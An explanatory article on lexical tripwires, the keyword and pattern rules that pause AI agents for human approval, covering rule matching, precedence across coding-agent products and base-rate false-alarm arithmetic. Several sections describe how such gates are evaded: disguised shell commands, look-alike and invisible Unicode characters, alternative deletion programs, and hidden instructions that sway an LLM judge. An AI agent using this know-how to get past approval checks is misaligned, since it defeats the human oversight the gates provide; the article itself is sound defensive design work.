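# Lexical tripwires: keyword and pattern rules that hand AI agent decisions to humans

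## What a lexical tripwire is and where it sits in an agent's work

A lexical tripwire is a keyword, phrase or text pattern whose appearance alone stops an AI agent and passes its next decision to a person. For example, the software around a coding assistant can pause and ask the user before running a command that begins with `rm`, the usual Unix command for deleting files. Similarly, a member of staff can take over from a support chatbot when a customer writes the word "lawyer".

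Word rules were in use long before AI agents existed, in spam filters, content moderation systems and data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential data leaving an organisation. With agents, the text being checked is often a command that is about to take effect.

### The agent, the tool call and the gate

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions in software. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts of an agent: a language model that makes the decisions, tools that let it look things up or change something, and written instructions. By this definition, a system that can find an order, refund it and email the customer is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions is not.

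The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call, or until an error or a turn limit ends it.

Every action therefore exists as text before it happens, so code called the gate can check it first. The gate typically works from three lists of rules. An allowlist covers actions that run freely, a denylist covers actions that the gate blocks, and an ask-list covers actions that need a person's approval. In this set-up, a lexical tripwire is an ask-list rule that matches wording in the action's text.

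Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space. The agent proposes the shell command `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder "build" and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The gate may first normalise the text, or rewrite it into a standard form so that trivial variants look alike. It then compares the result with its lists. The ask-list covers commands starting with `rm`, so the gate holds the call and passes the decision to a person, which is called an escalation.

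According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the program records an interruption instead of running the tool and saves the state of the task. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the task resumes from that state, even if the decision comes much later. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user sees the command with a short description and can approve it, approve it and skip further questions about similar commands, or refuse it. Refusing normally ends the agent's turn unless the user types a reason, in which case the reason goes to the model and the agent continues.

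Products resolve conflicts between rule lists differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The settings described in Docker's *Permissions* put allow rules ahead of ask rules. A command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule therefore waits for a person in Claude Code but runs without confirmation under Docker's order.

Anthropic also distinguishes these rules from instructions to the model. A sentence in the prompt such as "ask before deleting anything" influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows, because the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules.

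### A second example: the support agent

A customer of an internet provider might tell an AI support agent "I want to speak to a person", or mention a lawyer. The rule checks the incoming message before the agent has proposed anything, and a match leaves a person to decide how to reply.

Chat software suppliers document such rules. Social Intents' *Setting Up Escalation to Human Agents* tells customers to enter trigger phrases separated by commas, such as "talk to a human" or "representative". The software also accepts the pattern `*agent*`, which matches the word anywhere in a message, so it would presumably also match a complaint about a travel agent. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's chatbot builder, a ready-made "Escalate" topic starts when the system matches "talk to agent". IBM's *Connecting to a live agent* recommends planning a handover for sensitive subjects, including legal disputes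 and account breaches. A keyword list containing "lawyer" is one crude way to detect the legal disputes.

The two examples differ in who takes over from the agent. The coding agent hands control back to the user who set the task and probably knows what is in the "build" folder, while the support agent hands over to an employee who may be seeing the conversation for the first time.

### Where the name comes from

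In computer security, the word "tripwire" goes back to Tripwire, a program that Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released on 2 November 1992. It kept a record of the files on a Unix computer and reported any later additions, deletions or changes. Kim and Spafford explained in *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994) that the program and its name were based partly on the idea that administrators would plant decoy files with tempting names, such as "master-passwords", and useless contents. Ordinary users had no reason to open these files, so an alarm would very likely mean an intruder. When they wrote the paper, Kim and Spafford had not heard of anyone using the decoys successfully.

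Keyword rules lack the decoy's advantage because they also match legitimate work, such as the file deletions developers make every day. Legitimate changes also set off alarms in the original Tripwire program. Administrators reported finding hundreds of altered programs, then learning that a colleague had made the changes without telling anyone.

Agent software has since borrowed the term with a slightly different meaning. OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a documentation page for its safety-check library, describes a tripwire as what a check triggers when it detects a violation. By default, the tripwire blocks execution. The check can be another language model, as in OpenAI's example, which detects requests for help with maths homework. OpenAI has a separate feature, called an approval, that pauses the agent for a person. A lexical tripwire combines a check on wording with an approval.

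### How common human approval is

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian of UCLA examined 21 production agent systems as they stood in April 2026. They found that 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent is working, 14 have written policies, and 16 let people set limits on the folders, tools or networks an agent can reach.

Not all of the 15 systems use lexical tripwires. Some ask before every action. Others ask only when an action would leave a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little harm, or when the software estimates a high risk. Wang and colleagues list matching against dangerous patterns as one of several triggers, with Claude Code's blocklist and four add-on tools as examples.

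The figure for written policies also needs care, because developers and administrators write most of them. End users write only four of the policy layers in the survey (a product may have several layers, each a set of rules). Five layers depend on the model following text in its prompt, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

They also read the adoption figures as a natural experiment showing that human participation is more reliable than automation. The data don't establish this. The survey drew on public documentation and incident reports, so it shows what companies offer, but not how often people use these features or whether their decisions are good. Companies may also simply have copied one another.

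Claude Code now has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a trained model that sorts texts or actions into categories such as dangerous and harmless, reviews actions in the user's place. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a separate survey of research papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer such AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Claude Code still applies word rules in auto mode, so an action that matches an ask rule brings up a prompt.

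### Why designers choose word rules

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. This is generally called alert fatigue, the decline in a person's attention to alarms as alarms accumulate. Sending no actions to a reviewer leaves the agent unsupervised, so a gate needs a way to select which ones a person should review. Besides a word rule, the main options are a classifier and an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an action is acceptable given its context.

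Word rules are by far the fastest of these. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for methods of catching misbehaving agents, lists both the delay and the cost per query of 847 regular expressions as zero. (A regular expression is a compact notation for a text pattern, such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits".) Zero is a fair approximation. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a check on the content of a tool call took 5 to 7 microseconds in a test set-up and 3.68 milliseconds in a working product. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) timed Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, at 0.15 seconds per step. Its own model, which also writes a reason and, where needed, a question for the person, took 1.57 seconds. An LLM judge in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) needed 1.2 seconds per call. The tests used different hardware, but the differences weren't large enough to explain gaps this wide.

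The main agent in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test took 3.75 seconds per step by itself, so a developer would hardly notice another 0.15 seconds. Waiting for a human answer will usually take longer than any of these checks. Speed and price matter more to a company that screens millions of messages, because it pays for another model run every time it uses a judge.

A stronger reason is that a rule gives the same result on the same text every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes five layers of checks whose behaviour is fixed in code and configuration. In its design, a rejection by these checks can overrule a language model's approval, but never the reverse. The model is kept for questions of meaning, which the checks cannot settle.

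AWS also gives a security reason for having fixed logic make the final decision on what goes to a person. A language model that reads a hostile web page or email can pick up instructions hidden there and mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Hidden instructions cannot override a word rule, although an attacker may avoid triggering it through careful wording.

Fixed rules are also easy to inspect. A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes a support agent whose escalation logic fits in one function, with fifteen tests that cover every branch. Anyone can read the function and see which conditions lead to a handoff to a person. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a rule that lets an agent read files inside one project folder. A computer can check each request against that rule immediately, whereas a judge asked whether a password file is "relevant" to fixing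 a bug has to guess the user's circumstances. Inspection cannot, however, show the range of texts the rule will be applied to in use.

### What a word rule cannot see

A word rule checks wording, but the danger depends on an action's effect or somebody's intent. The command `rm -rf build` is routine if the folder holds files that the computer can regenerate in a minute, but disastrous if it holds the only copy of a client's photographs. Wang and colleagues give the example of "delete all .tmp files in the project directory", which is safe or unsafe depending on how the user's project works. No pattern can determine which from the instruction, because it contains no information about how the project works.

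Different words can also lead to the same result. A program other than `rm` can delete files, and a customer can threaten to sue without using the word "lawyer". Anthropic tells users that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each time a rule meets a case, one of four things happens:

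- **True alarm:** the rule fires and the case is dangerous. The agent was about to delete the photographs.
- **False alarm:** the rule fires and the case is harmless. A customer mentions that her sister is a lawyer.
- **Miss:** the rule stays silent and the case is dangerous. A customer writes "my solicitor will be in touch", and the list has only "lawyer".
- **Correct silence:** the rule stays silent and the case is harmless. The agent lists the files in a folder.

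"Dangerous" here means any case a person ought to see, including a support conversation the agent should not handle alone. Somebody has to judge whether a case is dangerous by looking at effects and intentions, because the rule cannot. The counts below are a made-up example for a rule that checks 1,000 tool calls.

| | Rule fires | Rule stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 40 | 10 | 50 |
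| Harmless calls | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases on which the rule fires, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous cases the rule misses, the other 10 of 50, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the rule fires, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a dangerous case, 40 of 78, or about 51%.

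People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this table the rate is 4% but the share is about 49%, because harmless calls outnumber dangerous ones by nineteen to one. The person answering the alarms sees only the calls in the left-hand column, about half of them harmless, and never sees the ten dangerous calls the tripwire missed.

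## How a rule matches text

Suppose a coding agent proposes `cd site && rm -rf build`, which enters the folder "site" and deletes the folder "build" inside it. The ask-list covers commands starting with `rm`, but this one starts with `cd`, so a plain comparison finds no match. Whether the gate hands the command to a human depends on which text it checks, how it rewrites that text, how it compares the result with the pattern, and which other rules also match.

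### Which text the gate checks

The user's message is the earliest text a rule can check. It suits a support agent, because customers usually ask for a human in their messages. It is much less useful for predicting a coding agent's next step. For example, "Free up some disk space" contains no alarming word, but the resulting commands could delete anything.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. That text may state a purpose that the command does not, such as "these photographs look like duplicates, so I will remove them". But a model that writes "I should not use rm here" would trigger a rule that matches "rm" even though it is behaving well, and a model may not mention everything it goes on to do.

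The tool call is the text closest to the action, and the permission rules of all the coding agents compared below check it. A call has several fields, but a rule normally checks only one. In the code editor Zed, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, a rule for terminal commands checks the whole command, but a rule for file edits checks only the file's path. A file-edit rule for the word "password" would therefore fire on an edit to `password-help.txt` but not when the agent writes a real password into `notes.txt`.

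Some software can check the content as well. The sample settings in *Permissions*, the documentation for a small agent project called ra, block the agent from writing any file that contains "API_KEY" or "SECRET". They would presumably also block a help page explaining where to put an API key. OpenCode's *Permissions* explains that in OpenCode, another coding agent, a rule for text searches checks the search expression and ignores the folder being searched. Anyone writing rules has to look up such details for each tool.

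Even the full text of a call may not show what the call does. For example, the command `python tidy.py` includes a script's name but not its contents. GitHub also warns that the web address rules in Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, don't detect an address stored in a file that a command reads.

A rule on a tool's output can be checked only after the tool has run, so it can keep a leaked password or a hostile instruction from reaching the model but cannot undo what the tool did, such as deleting a folder.

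### Rewriting characters before the comparison

A computer compares characters by their numeric codes, so two texts that look alike to a person can fail to match. Normalisation rewrites text to remove such differences, but each kind of normalisation also makes some harmless texts look like dangerous ones.

**Letter case.** Ignoring case lets a rule for "lawyer" match "Lawyer" and "LAWYER". Zed and Docker's agent software both ignore case unless the user changes the setting. This causes problems when changing the case of a letter changes a command's meaning. In Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, `git branch -d` deletes a line of work only if Git finds that it has been merged, while `git branch -D` deletes it regardless. A rule that ignores case cannot stop the second command without also stopping the first.

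**Variant forms of a character.** Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview* demonstrates that a program treats the two as different until it normalises them to one form. A stronger form of normalisation, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the full-width Latin letters found in Japanese text with the ordinary characters. It also turns "10²" into "102", so a rule that matches three digits in a row would then match it.

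**Look-alike letters.** NFKC does not change the Cyrillic "а", because it is a separate letter that only looks like the Latin "a". *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026), the current version of a Unicode technical standard, specifies ways to detect possible deception with such letters. Its table pairs about 6,565 characters with their look-alikes, by paultendo's count in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program uses the table to convert each text into a "skeleton", then compares the skeletons.

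The gate has to convert the rule as well as the text. The table replaces "m" with "rn" because the two look alike in many fonts, so the skeleton of `rm` is `rrn`. A gate that converted only the command would never match a rule for `rm`. The documentation of a Perl implementation on MetaCPAN accordingly warns against displaying, storing or transmitting skeletons.

NFKC and the look-alike table also conflict on the 31 characters in paultendo's title. One is the old long "ſ", which NFKC turns into "s" and the look-alike table turns into "f", so the result depends on which step runs first. Look-alike matching can also flag harmless text. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the same skeleton as the English "cop", so at a support desk with Russian-speaking customers, a rule meant to catch mentions of the police could flag complaints about litter.

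**Invisible characters.** A zero-width space is invisible on screen, but inside "lawyer" it splits the word in two for a program. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, Copilot CLI by default removes hidden characters from the output of tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. This cleans the text that reaches the model but doesn't affect how permission rules are matched against commands.

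Thai and Khmer writers can use the zero-width space to mark where a word ends, so deleting it runs neighbouring words together, and a pattern may match across the join. Replacing it with an ordinary space avoids that problem, but turns "lawyer" with a zero-width space inside it into "law yer".

### Splitting a shell command into its parts

A shell, the program that runs typed commands, accepts several commands on one line. If they are joined by `&&`, the shell runs the second only if the first succeeded. If they are joined by a vertical bar (`|`), it passes the first command's output to the second. A gate that parses these symbols splits `cd site && rm -rf build` into `cd site` and `rm -rf build`. The second part starts with `rm`, so the ask rule now fires.

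Zed and Claude Code split commands this way, as does Junie, the coding agent described in JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*. Claude Code and Junie run a chained command without prompting the user only if every part has permission. In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even one inside a loop or another command.

Claude Code also strips certain wrappers, which are programs whose only purpose is to run another program. A rule for `npm test` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which adds a time limit. If a command begins by setting a variable, an allow rule still matches if the variable is on a list of known safe ones, whereas a deny or ask rule matches whatever the variable is. When Claude Code cannot determine whether the variable matters, it prompts the user.

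Parsing shell commands is hard, and products deal with the difficult cases mainly by asking more often:

- Junie always asks about a command that runs over several lines, unless the line breaks are inside quotation marks or join one long command.
- Claude Code asks in its Manual mode when it cannot fully parse a command, and also when a command exceeds 10,000 characters.
- Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks when a command redirects its input or output, for example into a file, even if an allow rule matches. Google's *Policy engine* explains how to switch this off for a particular rule.
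- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, splits only simple chains of plain words. If a command contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, OpenAI's *Rules* has Codex treat the whole script as one command.

With the last approach, an allow rule for `git add` does not also allow the other commands in the script. The approach is only as strict as the setting for commands that match no rule.

These precautions produce alarms during ordinary work. *Stop asking me* (2026) is a developer's account of writing more than 80 allow patterns for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting their colons, spaces and wildcards. Permission prompts still appeared for chained commands, such as one that entered a project folder, fetched the latest changes and listed the first five. The developer eventually replaced the patterns with one broad permission.

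At least some of these prompts may have been justified. Claude Code now prompts the user when a command enters a different folder and then runs Git, because Git can run scripts stored in that folder. But a prompt that appears during every routine update gives the user a reason to switch the rules off.

Other alarms look like parsing mistakes. In the Cursor forum thread *How does command allowlist/denylist really work?*, a user asked why the code editor kept requesting permission to run `grep`, a search program already on the allowlist. The search text contained a vertical bar inside quotation marks. The cause is unclear, but the matcher may have treated the quoted bar as a link between two commands.

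### AgentTrust's normaliser

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source gate that also tries to undo deliberate disguises. A shell accepts the same command in many forms. For example, a script can store the letters `rm` in a variable and then use the variable, or write letters as numeric codes. AgentTrust's normaliser has nine rewriting steps for such tricks, including substituting stored values, decoding numeric codes, and rejoining words split by quotation marks.

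AgentTrust's normaliser rewrites the text of a command into a set of variants without running any part of it, since running it could do the damage. AgentTrust then checks the original and each variant against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and uses the most severe verdict. Rewriting can therefore add alarms but never cancel one. For example, a security analyst who searches a log for an encoded `rm` might set off the rule meant for an actual `rm` command.

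Yang tested AgentTrust on 630 commands and reports that it gave the correct verdict for about 93% of the disguised ones. The figure would probably be lower on new commands, because when a test command exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the command in the test. The number of disguised commands is also uncertain, because Yang gives a total of about 95 but the counts for the five batches add up to 120.

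Switching the normaliser off gives better evidence of its contribution. The false negative rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%, and the share of correct verdicts fell from 95.4% to 90.3%. That is 32 more misses among the 344 commands that AgentTrust should have blocked, and 32 fewer correct verdicts among all 630 commands. Since these counts match, the normaliser apparently caught 32 dangerous commands without causing a net increase in errors elsewhere. However, only 188 of the test commands were harmless, so the test provides little evidence about rare false alarms.

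The figures don't support Yang's claim that the normaliser is responsible for the whole 93%. The 32 commands are at most about a third of the disguised ones, and AgentTrust would have judged most of the others correctly without the normaliser. In a second test of 300 commands, few of them disguised, switching the normaliser off made no difference.

The normaliser also removes only the outer layer when one disguise sits inside another, which is a known gap. Yang considered a full parser for shell commands but judged it complicated, and feared that developers would be tempted to let it run parts of the input. The parser remains on the project's list of planned work.

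### Comparing the text with a pattern

The crudest rule looks for a string of letters anywhere in the text. A rule for `rm` fires on `npm run format`, a command that typically tidies code layout, because "format" contains "rm". In a support chat, a rule for "sue" fires on "I have an issue with my router", so it also fires on a large share of ordinary complaints.

Regular expressions solve this with `\b`, which marks the edge of a word. In Zed's documentation, the pattern `\brm\b` matches "rm" but not "storm". The symbol `^` makes a pattern match only at the start of the text. The table applies four patterns to four commands. The third command runs a program in a container, a sealed-off environment, and then discards the container.

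| Pattern | `rm -rf build` | `rm notes.txt` | `docker run --rm app` | `npm run format` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` anywhere | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| `\brm\b` (whole word) | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| `^rm\b` (first word) | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| exactly `rm -rf build` | fires | silent | silent | silent |

The whole-word rule still fires on the container command because a hyphen counts as the edge of a word. Requiring `rm` to come first removes that false alarm, but this works on chained commands only if the gate has split them into separate commands. The exact rule fires only on the command it specifies, so it is useful for permitting one known command but nearly useless for catching deletions in general.

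Most coding agents offer prefixes and wildcards, which are easier to write. In Claude Code, the pattern `ls *` covers the file-listing command `ls` with any options. Without the space, `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program. Junie avoids the problem by comparing whole words, so a rule for `git` doesn't cover `git-annex`. GitHub's pattern `git:*` similarly matches `git push` but not `gitea`.

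A wildcard can match different amounts of text in different products. In Junie, `*` stops at the slash between folder names and `**` continues past it. In OpenCode, a single `*` also crosses slashes. In Claude Code's rules for shell commands, `*` matches any text, including spaces. Its rules for web addresses are stricter, so `example.*` matches example.org but not example.evil.com, which an attacker could register.

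Codex compares commands word by word. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, matches `gh pr view 7888` but not the same command with an option between `pr` and `view`. Rules that try to control a command's options or addresses generally have this weakness, and Anthropic calls them fragile. Its example is a rule meant to allow downloads from GitHub over `http`, which fails to match the same address over `https`. Because this is an allow rule, the failure leads to an extra question. A deny rule with the same weakness would fail to block the command, which would then be checked against the remaining rules.

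Regular expressions are more precise, but their mistakes are harder to spot. One of Zed's sample deny rules matches `rm -rf` followed by a slash or a tilde, presumably to protect the whole disk and the user's home folder. The pattern doesn't specify where the path ends, so it also blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes one temporary folder. Gemini CLI converts a tool's arguments into a data format before matching, so `^` matches the start of that data rather than the start of the command. Google advises users to avoid `^` in these patterns.

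Some products help people test their rules. Zed has a checker for trying out patterns. Codex lets the author list commands that a rule should and should not match, and checks these examples when it loads the rule. This check would catch the `format` mistake if the author thought to include `npm run format`.

### When several rules match, or none does

JetBrains illustrates precedence with two rules. The first makes the agent ask before running `npm install`, which downloads other people's code, and the second allows any command that starts with `npm`. Both match when an agent tries to install a package. The table shows what equivalent rules would do in seven agents, based on each maker's documented order of precedence.

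| Agent | Documentation | Which rule wins | `npm install` under the two rules | If no rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | deny, then ask, then allow | asks | asks, except for read-only commands (Manual mode) |
| Zed | Zed | deny, then ask, then allow | asks | asks |
| Junie | JetBrains | the first match in the list | asks | asks |
| OpenCode | OpenCode | the last match in the list | runs | asks, but a built-in rule matches and allows everything |
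| Docker's agent | Docker | deny, then allow, then ask | runs | depends on the safety mode |
| Gemini CLI | Google | the highest priority number | depends on the numbers | asks before writing files or running commands |
| Copilot CLI | GitHub | deny, then allow | no ask rule to write | asks, except for read-only actions |

Junie and OpenCode treat the order of rules in a list in opposite ways. If someone copied the rules from one to the other without reversing their order, the agent would be allowed to take an action it should have asked a human about, and neither rule would look wrong. Codex avoids this problem by applying the strictest decision among all matching rules.

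Putting restrictions first also prevents useful exceptions. In Claude Code, if a rule denies every command starting with `aws`, no allow rule can make an exception, even for a harmless listing of stored files. OpenCode's order makes exceptions easy. Its built-in rules require approval before the agent reads files ending in `.env`, which often hold passwords, or files with `.env.` in their names. A later rule allows files ending in `.env.example`, which normally contain only placeholders.

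The default for unmatched actions determines how much depends on the ask-list. If the default is to ask, a command that the list misses still goes to a person unless an allow rule covers it, so the serious mistakes are those in the allowlist. OpenCode also asks when nothing matches, but its first built-in rule allows every action, so an action runs unless a later rule catches it, and only the `.env` rules interrupt a new user's agent. AgentTrust also allows unmatched actions by default, although an administrator can send them to review.

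The allowlist also grows while people work, because many prompts let them save their answer. GitHub warns that approving `rm ./this-file.txt` for the rest of a session allows every `rm` command, including one that deletes everything in the folder. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says that deny rules still override saved approvals in Copilot CLI. In Claude Code, ask rules also override saved approvals.

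Other settings can determine whether an ask rule leads to a question. In Docker's system, a user can override an ask rule in an agent's configuration file by choosing one of the more permissive safety modes or a restricted mode meant for unattended work. Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny" when it runs without a person present.

Zed has a few rules that no setting can override. They block commands that recursively delete the whole disk, the home folder, or the current or parent folder, however the agent writes the options. But Zed's *Sandboxing* calls the permission rules "of limited use" against complicated scripts and recommends restrictions that the operating system enforces.

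### Five actions through one small rule set

The made-up rule set below resembles the products' own examples. The gate splits chained commands and checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

- **Deny:** `sudo *` (commands run with administrator rights)
- **Ask:** `\brm\b` (the whole word "rm", anywhere in a command)
- **Allow:** `git *` and `npm *`
- **If nothing matches:** ask

| Proposed action | Rule that decides | Result | Correct? |
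|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | allow `npm *` | runs | yes |
| `cd site && rm -rf build` | ask `\brm\b` | asks | yes |
| `sudo reboot` | deny `sudo *` | blocked | yes |
| `git commit -m "Stop using rm in build script"` | ask `\brm\b` | asks | no, false alarm |
| `git clean -fd` | allow `git *` | runs | no, miss |

The fourth action only saves a version of the code with a note attached, and the note contains "rm". The fifth deletes files that Git is not tracking, so Git may have no copy to restore. It contains no word on the ask-list, and the broad allow rule lets it run.

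Changing the ask rule to `^rm\b` removes the false alarm, because the fourth command starts with `git`. But the new rule misses `git rm`, Git's own command for deleting files, which the old rule happened to catch. `git *` would now allow it.

Replacing `git *` with separate rules for `git status`, `git diff` and `git commit` fixes both misses, because `git clean` and `git rm` then match no rule and wait for a person by default. However, `git log`, `git fetch` and every other harmless Git command also wait for a person until somebody adds a rule for each.

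## Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Agents propose far more harmless actions than dangerous ones, so most of what a gate checks is routine, such as `git log` or `git fetch`. Even a rule that fires on only a small share of harmless actions can therefore produce mostly false alarms.

The calculations below use one made-up example. A company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, which is a base rate of 0.1%. The company's tripwire has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

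### Calculating precision

The tripwire fires on 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and on about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore get about 209 alarms a day, of which 9 are real, so precision is about 4%.

The general formula uses *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given danger into the chance of danger given an alarm. Dividing real alarms by false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

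real alarms / false alarms = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

The last fraction is 90% divided by 2%, or 45, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 45. That makes an alarm informative, but the odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 22.

Better recall barely improves precision. If the tripwire caught all ten dangerous actions, precision would rise from 4.3% to 4.8%. With nine caught, as in the example, reaching 50% precision would require cutting false alarms to nine a day. That is a false positive rate of 9 in 9,990, or about 0.09%, which is 22 times lower than the example's rate.

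Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when most alarms are false. The tripwire classifies about 98% of actions correctly, but a rule that never fires would classify about 99.9% correctly. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calls accuracy irrelevant in security because ignoring a harmless event raises it as much as catching an attack. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some use it for the false positive rate, which is 2% in the example, and others for the share of alarms that are false, which is 96%.

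### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real, but if its false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise intrusions.

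He admitted that his inputs were subjective, but the conclusion holds for any inputs with a low enough base rate. It doesn't rule out good detection. In the test results he reviewed, some detectors that search for known attack patterns, as word rules do, came close to the required false positive rate, though he left open whether they would do as well outside the tests. Several detectors that flag unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times too high.

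Later measurements suggest that danger can be even rarer among alarms than Axelsson feared. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams suppress false positives, cites figures from a real security operations centre with 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these alerts, roughly 2 to 13 a day, concerned true attacks. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, so precision is either 0.01% or about 27%, depending on whether a failed attempt counts as dangerous. A further 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason, much like an `rm` rule firing on a routine clean-up.

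Erbacher calculated how many analysts such rates would require. With 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day and false alarms on 0.37% of network packets, analysts would face about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 an hour, every shift would need about 37,000 analysts. The total is large partly because Erbacher treats each packet as a separate case. He notes that analysing whole sessions is less of a problem.

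### Precision changes with the base rate

Precision measured in a test applies only where danger is about as common as in the test. The table shows the same tripwire, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, checking 10,000 actions at five base rates.

| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 8.1% | 729 | 184 | 80% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
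| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% |

The 8.1% row uses the share of misbehaving runs in the main test set of *StepShield*, which describes that share as realistic. Many test sets have a higher share of harmful cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both harmful and harmless cases. One of their detectors would have a precision of about 80% on their test data, half of which are attacks. They calculate that this would fall to 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% were.

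*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compared the precision predicted by Bayes' rule with measured results. A detector had an average precision of about 95% on two data sets in which most or all cases were genuine. On a third data set, where only 10.5% of cases were genuine, its measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless actions the agents take. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that the benchmark's makers designed to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, that difference alone lowers precision from 11.7% to 3.9%. An `rm` rule will fire more often for a developer who often deletes folders than for one who mostly edits text. A company therefore needs to measure the false positive rate on its own agents' work.

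To show with 95% confidence that a rule meets the 0.09% target, a tester would need more than 3,300 harmless actions without a false alarm. The same study included a detector that flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.4%. In the example, that rate would mean 40 false alarms a day against 9 real ones.

### How errors add up over rules and steps

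Several rules that each rarely misfire can together produce the 2% false positive rate in the example. Suppose each rule fires on 0.1% of harmless actions, independently of the others. A harmless action then has a 0.999^20, or about 98%, chance of passing 20 rules, which gives a combined false positive rate of about 2%. With 100 rules, the combined rate rises to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and the company would get about 950 false alarms a day. Keeping the combined rate at 0.09% would require each of the 100 rules to fire on no more than about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

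Rules are rarely independent in practice. One for `rm` and one for `-rf` often fire on the same command, which then needs only one review. The combined rate would stay at 0.1% if all hundred rules fired on the same actions, and would reach 10% if no two rules ever fired on the same action. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and overlap can lower the rate substantially. But rules that overlap on harmless actions probably overlap on dangerous ones too, in which case the extra rules catch few additional dangerous actions.

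*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies similar arithmetic to people under surveillance. The expected number of chance matches for an innocent person is the number of attributes checked multiplied by the chance of each match. Requiring several matches before raising an alarm quickly reduces false alarms. With the hundred independent rules above, two or more would fire on only about 0.5% of harmless actions. But a dangerous command that matched just one rule would run without review.

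False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a task. If a rule fires independently on 1% of harmless steps, about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks will stop at least once (1 − 0.99^50). At the example's rate of 2%, about 64% will.

Alarms tend to cluster within a task, because an agent that deletes one temporary file often deletes several. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this with a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags about 5% of harmless calls. The median harmless episode had 23 calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of episodes would have at least one, but only 59% did. Clustering doesn't change the number of alarms but concentrates them in fewer tasks, so fewer users are interrupted, but some are interrupted repeatedly.

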